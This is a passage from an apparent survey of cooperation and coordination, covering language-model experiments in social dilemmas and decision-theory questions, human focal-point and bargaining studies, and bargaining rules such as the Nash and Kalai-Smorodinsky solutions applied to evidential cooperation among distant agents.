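An average payoff can hide which models lose out by cooperating. GPT 5.4 mini defects at every score. If the other four models always cooperated, the average payoff over all pairings, including each model's games with itself, would be 1.8, equal to the highest in any condition. But each of the four would get nothing from its games with GPT. The four rate GPT as highly similar to themselves, and it does answer many moral and personality questions as they do. Its choice in the dilemma doesn't vary with theirs, however, so the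 copying probability *b* between GPT and any of them is zero.

### Similarity that models infer or hear about

Agents could avoid some of these problems by working out how similar a partner is. In *A game theory for foundation models*, Meulemans and colleagues gave models no similarity percentage. According to Kundu and colleagues, each agent saw a full record of earlier play, either between the two agents or by both of them separately against the same scripted opponents. Agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their theory of embedded agents, which treat their own plans as evidence about similar partners.

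A record of past behaviour is better evidence than an unexplained score, and the models must draw their own conclusions from it. But when agents have already played each other, reciprocity is an older explanation for their cooperation: each rewards the other's cooperation and punishes defection. The games against scripted opponents are more informative because two agents that have played only the same third parties have no past treatment of each other to reciprocate. Each might still conclude from the record that the other tends to cooperate, and respond to that rather than to any similarity.

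In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of language models play a 20-round game. In each round, both models received 10 points and chose how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half of the games, the experimenters told each model that its opponent was another AI agent. In the other half, they falsely told each model that it was playing against itself, using its own name. They also told some models to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own payoff.

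A second version used reworded instructions, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasons. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model believed it was facing itself, in games where both players had the same aim.

| Aim | Model | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective welfare | GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 |
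| Collective welfare | Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Own payoff | GPT-4o | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Own payoff | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.3 | +0.5 |

Evidential reasoning predicts the increase among selfish models. Each point in the pool returns 0.8 points to the player who contributed it, so contributing raises that player's expected score in a single round when *b* exceeds 1/4. Evidential reasoning does not explain the fall among models that put collective welfare first. Each point they contribute becomes 1.6 points for the pair, so they should contribute everything, whoever the opponent is. Long and Teplica suspect that these models became wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

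Most of the effect on the selfish models disappeared in the second version. Three things changed at once, so it isn't clear which was responsible, but repeating the rules may have worked as a hint. In a few rounds, all in games against "itself", Claude treated the restated rules in its written reasoning as a reminder that might call for a new strategy, and in one game it counted seven such reminders.

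Long and Teplica then had four real copies of each model play together. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective aim had previously given less when told that it was facing itself, but now it gave up to 2.5 points more. Qwen3 with the selfish aim also gave more, Llama 4 with the selfish aim gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Knowing the other player's model name doesn't establish whether that player will reason the same way about this particular game. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln that compared information about a shared model with information about shared reasoning, and found that cooperation followed the expectation of shared reasoning, not a shared model.

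### Asking models about decision theory

Researchers can ask a model about its decision theory directly instead of inferring it from the model's play. Caspar Oesterheld and four colleagues published a dataset of questions on Newcomb-like problems for this purpose, and Kundu and colleagues used it as one of their benchmarks. Some questions test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, while others ask for its attitude where decision theories disagree. In one attitude question, two exact copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first chooses before the second, but the second doesn't see the choice, and the model is asked whether to cooperate or defect.

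Oesterheld's team found that more capable models tend to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes its tests of the model. This trend is compatible with the finding that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in ordinary social dilemmas, because even evidential decision theory recommends defecting against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to one's own.

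The trend doesn't show that better reasoning leads to the evidential view. Philosophers who reason very well still disagree about Newcomb's problem. A more capable model may also have absorbed more writing in favour of cooperating with a copy, or may recognise more easily which answer the question seems to invite. A model also may not act on the view it states. Kundu and colleagues' method can test this. If a model that endorses evidential reasoning also acts on it, the model should change its choice when the payoffs move the threshold, and should ignore a score that comes from tossing coins.

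## Coordination when interests conflict

In a pure matching game, neither player cares which match they reach, but in practice people often do. Two firms may both gain from a common technical standard while each prefers its own. Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem battle of the sexes, and its payoffs differ only slightly from those of the matching game.

| Battle of the sexes | Bob: A | Bob: B |
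|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 6, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: B | 0, 0 | 5, 6 |

Matching on A and matching on B are both equilibria, and neither is better for both players, so payoff dominance can't select one, though it can in Hi-Lo. Ann prefers to match on A and Bob prefers to match on B, but each loses only 1 by accepting the other's favourite and at least 5 by failing to match. In a third equilibrium, each chooses their own favourite with probability 6/11. They then match just under half the time and get about 2.73 each on average, so both would do better by matching on either option.

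The outcome also depends on how the players describe their options. If Ann and Bob reason alike and both conclude "choose A", they match, but if both conclude "choose my favourite", or both conclude "give way", they will choose differently. Described in these last terms, this is a divergence game, because they match only if one player insists and the other gives way.

### Schelling on tacit and open bargaining

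Schelling thought that focal points could settle such conflicts even when they favour one side, writing that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) recounts his example of two army commanders who want to stop advancing without a battle. A river or a ridge may strike both as the obvious place to stop. It may leave one army with more territory, but the commander who gets less has to accept it if each expects the other to stop there.

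In Schelling's $100 question, 36 of 41 people divided the money evenly between piles A and B, and nobody stood to gain from making either pile larger. In tacit bargaining, the players claim shares of the same money without talking, so each would like a larger share but risks getting nothing by asking for too much. An even split may then attract people because it is fair as well as obvious.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tried to separate salience from fairness in 1992 by adding a cue that pointed to an uneven split. They dealt each player four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 together, and each player named the amount they wanted. Both players got what they asked for if their demands came to no more than £10. Of the players with two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5, compared with 48 per cent of those with one ace and 52 per cent of those with three. A third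 of the players with one ace asked for £2.50, but only 12 per cent of those with three asked for £7.50, and 24 per cent chose £6 as a compromise. The deal clearly affected the demands, but not necessarily through salience, since a player who supplies three of the four aces may feel that she deserves more.

Schelling also held that focal points shape bargaining in which the players can talk. For example, if the players have a fixed deadline, nobody has time to reply at the last moment, so their final claims are a tacit game. If both know which division would stand out in that game, they can expect to settle on it, and neither has much reason to accept a worse one earlier.

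### Ten cents

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how well a salient label helps players coordinate when their payoffs differ. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When any match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X. In the other versions, matching on X paid one player $5 and the other slightly or much more, and matching on Y reversed the payoffs.

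| Larger payoff | All players who chose X | Those whom X favoured | Those whom Y favoured | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both get $5) | 76% | | | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | about 27% | about 77% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | about 62% | about 34% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | about 60% | about 36% | 47% |

Isoni and colleagues report the overall shares and match rates, and the two middle columns follow from these if the two roles were equally common. Tossing a coin would produce a match half the time, so players did worse than chance in all three unequal games. They did worst when the payoffs differed by only ten cents, because most players in both roles chose the option that paid the other player more. With larger differences, most players in both roles chose the option that paid themselves more.

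Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with all the payoffs tripled or divided by ten. Larger stakes led more people to choose the salient label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference to coordination when payoffs were unequal.

Players' own explanations suggest that unequal payoffs change where their reasoning starts. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, had 142 students at two German universities play coordination games in teams of two. Each student sent their teammate a recommended choice and the reasons for it. The computer then picked one teammate's final decision at random, which gave both a reason to be persuasive. When payoffs were equal, the students tended to start from the labels, and many reasoned as a team with the other side. When payoffs were unequal, most started from the money, assumed that an unreflective opponent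 would go for the larger amount, and then worked out a reply, as in level-k reasoning. One student thought that anyone could afford to give in over four cents and expected the other side to think so too, so recommended taking the larger payoff.

### Discs on a table

In 2013 Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Sugden and Kei Tsutsui presented the same conflict as a bargaining problem, using an early version of the Bargaining Table that language models later played. There were two discs, and each player separately claimed one or both. Players kept what they had claimed unless both had claimed the same disc, in which case both got nothing. In some layouts each disc was closer to one of the players, and in others the positions gave no such hint. The table shows players' average earnings as a share of the discs' total value, which with two discs is close to the rate of agreement.

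| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Closeness clearly helped when the discs were worth 6 and 5, and it still helped a little at 8 and 3. At 10 and 1 the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they first seem to. Changing the payoffs from equal to 6 and 5 reduced coordination by similar amounts, about 20 points on the board and about 18 in the X and Y game. Closeness was a stronger cue when payoffs were equal, so more of its effect remained.

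The designs also differ in what a player can infer from the cue. A disc's position suggests whose disc it is, so each player can think "this one is mine and that one is yours", but the order of X and Y has no bearing on who should get more money. In the X and Y game, the players had to pick the same way of dividing the money. The answer sheets, reproduced in Crawford and colleagues' web appendix, listed both players' payoffs beside each letter, so it was hard to think about X without thinking about who would come out ahead.

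*Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) later tested the strength of the cue by having players try to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice and one, two, six or ten white ones. The red slice paid one player more, and one of the white slices paid the other more. Players chose red about 20 per cent more often with ten white slices than with one, whether or not their interests conflicted, although conflict still made them choose it less. Adding white slices mostly had no effect in games where some matching choices paid the players more unequally, or paid more in total, than others.

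In a second experiment the same people saw all four pies. They chose red more often in almost every game, and the number of slices no longer mattered. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that once people had recognised the red slice as the solution on a large pie, they chose it on small ones too.

In battle of the sexes, the players disagree about which match is better, and either match gives them unequal payoffs. Both features could disrupt coordination. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated them in a "pizza night" game, in which a couple must meet at one of two pizza restaurants. One partner enjoys pizza more and so does better at either restaurant. Pairs coordinated more often than in battle of the sexes, even when the payoffs were 17 and 4, though less often than when payoffs were equal. Disagreement about where to meet therefore harms coordination more than unequal payoffs do.

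Cues that single out a player may work better than cues that single out an option. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, a match paid 600 points to one player and 200 to the other, and pairs matched on the first player's preferred option only 19 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 63 per cent when the first player could leave the game for 100 points each, although nobody had reason to do so. It was 62 per cent when the first player moved first but the second could not see the move. Neither change affected the payoffs for matching, but each gave both players a way to tell who should insist and who should give way.

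The evidence on open bargaining only partly supports Schelling's claim. In 2014 the team that ran the disc experiment let players see and revise each other's claims for 90 seconds. Players rarely left discs unclaimed, and among divisions that used every disc they favoured the least unequal. Closeness mattered mainly when several divisions tied on both counts, and then it influenced who got the larger share. In open bargaining, players seem to look first at the payoffs and use other cues to choose between divisions that the payoffs don't separate.

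### Alike, but in different positions

Two people who reason alike can disagree about how to share a gain because they would receive different parts of it. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects her copy to do as she does can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and choose the better one. If the players' positions differ, "do as your copy does" may not determine an outcome, because the copy has different options or different things to gain.

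In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) encountered this problem in a theory for agents who may have copies elsewhere. A "linking" is his term for a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because two agents who believe it both cooperate. "We will choose differently" isn't, because each agent who believes it expects to gain by defecting, so both defect.

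In battle of the sexes, the beliefs "we will both choose A" and "we will both choose B" each come true if both players hold them, but the players prefer different ones. Armstrong notes that agents in unequal positions can disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns a decision into a negotiation. He regards his theory as incomplete until it includes a fair, or at least agreed, way of dividing the gains.

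The problem is more pressing for agents who can never negotiate. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason about such problems the way we do but want different things. They can't affect or contact one another. But if someone here helps distant agents achieve their aims at little sacrifice to her own, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping with hers. A causal decision theorist would see no reason to take part, for the same reason that she would defect against a copy of herself.

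Oesterheld uses an example with three players, whose decisions are closely correlated, to show how hard it is to share the gains. The players can post cakes to each other but can't talk. Player 1 has one strawberry and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. These are some of the possible outcomes, counting each cake of a player's less preferred flavour as 1.

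| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own cake | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 gets one strawberry cake | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Player 2 gets both strawberry cakes | 4 | 8 | 2 |

In both exchanges, player 2 sends one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3, who sends back a strawberry cake. The exchanges differ only in whether player 1 also gives up her strawberry cake. To decide, she would need to know what keeping it indicates about the other two players. She can't infer this from their similarity to her, because neither of them faces that choice.

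Oesterheld proposes that all agents maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. Suppose Ann and Bob can each produce either 2 for themselves or 3 for the other. If each counts their own payoff double, both keep the 2, but if both weight the two payoffs equally, they get 3 each. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves more generally that when each agent contributes separately to everyone's payoffs and can vary its contribution smoothly, agents who use different weights always miss some change that would benefit them all.

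The agents still have to find the same weights, and no natural scale exists for comparing one agent's payoffs with another's. Scoring a strawberry cake as 4 and a vanilla cake as 1 describes the same tastes for player 2 as scoring them 400 and 100, but an unweighted sum would favour player 2 far more with the larger numbers. Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same gain from cooperating, though measuring whether the gains are equal raises the question of scale again.

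### Two rules for dividing $100

Treutlein instead considers rules from bargaining theory that pick an outcome directly and don't depend on the scale of anyone's payoffs. The two best-known rules both start from the disagreement point, which is what the players get without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution, which is different from Nash equilibrium, maximises the product of the players' gains over that point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most she could gain.

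Suppose that Ann and Bob each claim a share of $100 and get nothing if their claims add up to more than that. Ann values every dollar equally. Bob does too, up to $50, but he has no use for more. If Bob gets *b* dollars, the Nash solution maximises (100 − *b*)*b*, which is highest when *b* is 50, so they split the money evenly. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to each person's best possible gain, which is $100 for Ann and $50 for Bob, so she gets $66.67 and he gets $33.33.

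If Bob could use all the money, both rules would give each player $50. His limit removes only divisions that neither rule would have chosen. The Nash solution does not depend on such options, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does, because it takes into account the most each player could hope to get. Each principle has some appeal, so two careful reasoners could settle on different rules.

| Payoffs in dollars | Bob claims by Nash | Bob claims by Kalai-Smorodinsky |
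|---|---|---|
| Ann claims by Nash | 50, 50 | 50, 33.33 |
| Ann claims by Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0, 0 | 66.67, 33.33 |

If Ann and Bob each follow their own preferred rule, their claims total $116.67 and they both get nothing. If each follows the other's preferred rule, they leave $16.67 unclaimed. Both following the same rule is an equilibrium, whichever rule it is, but they prefer different rules. Choosing a rule is therefore a coordination problem with conflicting interests, just like dividing the money.

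Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is a more likely focal point than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It is simple to state, it follows from a few plausible axioms, and several models in which players exchange offers lead to it. Searches of the academic literature also return more than ten times as many papers about it, though Treutlein admits this may be partly because it came first and bears a famous name. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can also treat shared aims oddly. Suppose three players divide a gain of 1 and two of them want the same thing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared aim and half to the third player, while the Nash solution gives two-thirds to the shared aim.

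These are reasons to expect that someone who studies bargaining theory will find the Nash solution, but they are weaker evidence about what a distant agent will do. Treutlein describes the inference as a judgement of psychological plausibility. People don't reliably follow the Nash solution. In experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues began in 1979, two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. The Nash solution is 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are worth. Players often agreed on this when each knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, they often equalised their expected winnings instead. With prizes of $20 and $5, that would mean 20 tickets for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other.

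To use the Nash solution, the players must also agree on the disagreement point. If Ann could get $20 without Bob, the solution would give her $60 and him $40. In ordinary bargaining, the players can see what happens if talks fail. Distant agents never hold talks, so they must decide what to count as failure. They could assume that everyone would just pursue their own aims, or that everyone would act to strengthen their bargaining position.

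Agents who agree on the outcome may still not agree on who does what. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two agents can produce any pair of payoffs that adds up to 1, and the Nash solution gives each of them 1 in total. They reach it if each produces 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for the other, or if each produces 2 for itself and −1 for the other. If the first agent produces 2 and −1 while the second splits evenly, they get 2.5 and −0.5, so the second agent would have been better off without cooperating. The even split is an obvious focal point here, and Treutlein expects such ambiguity to be rare when returns diminish smoothly.

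### Deciding before the positions are known

Agents might avoid the conflict by asking what they would have agreed to before they knew their positions. If a coin toss will decide which of two players is Ann and which is Bob, matching on A and matching on B are both worth 5.5 to each player. Neither player now prefers one letter, but they still have to choose the same one, so battle of the sexes becomes a matching game that they need a focal point to solve.

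Not knowing who will be Ann and who will be Bob doesn't settle the division of the $100 either. A player who is equally likely to be Ann or Bob expects $50 on average from any division that gives Bob no more than he can use. Only a player who dislikes risk has a reason to prefer the even split.

When one plan produces more in total than the others, agents who don't yet know their circumstances can identify it. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will share control of a cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Each will choose between a button that sends some cake to themselves and one that sends 20 per cent more to the other agent. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. Suppose the smaller amount is one cake and the two flavours are equally likely.

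| Plan | If it makes strawberry | If it makes vanilla | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to themselves | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both send it to whoever likes it more | 4.4, 0 | 0, 4.4 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents prefer the third plan. If the machine then turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 gains nothing by keeping to that plan. Agent 2 will send cake to himself, as he would have done without any plan, so agent 1's cooperation is no evidence that agent 2 will do anything for agent 1 in return. Both would still do better under the second plan than by acting alone. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit before they learn their positions, or adopt a general policy of acting as they would have committed to act. This is good advice for an agent that can still follow it, but it gives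 no self-interested reason to an agent that already knows it drew the worse position and has made no commitment.

Knowing one's position can also undo cooperation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, people in a long line can each keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. An evidential reasoner who doesn't know her place gives, because there is probably someone in front of her who reasons as she does. If everyone knows their place, the first person keeps the $2 because nobody is in front of her. The second can foresee this and also keeps the $2, and so on down the line.

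Some plans give players no reason to deviate after they learn their positions. In Oesterheld's version of the Platonia dilemma, twenty people each receive a letter, and those who reply win a prize only if exactly five do. If each replies with probability 1/4, exactly five replies arrive only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If all twenty decide before looking that numbers 1 to 5 will reply, those five are sure to win. The numbers give the players different roles that they otherwise lack, and everyone has the same chance of being among the five. A person who finds that she is number 12 gains nothing by replying, because a sixth reply would cancel the prize.

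The twenty still have to think of the same five numbers. Exact copies could use any set, but agents who aren't exact copies need one that stands out, and 1 to 5 is a natural choice for people who haven't seen their numbers. Someone who first considers the problem after seeing a 12 may find 11 to 15 just as natural. Oesterheld makes a similar point about weights. An agent who accepts a rule because it benefits her learns little about whether the agents it harms will accept it too.
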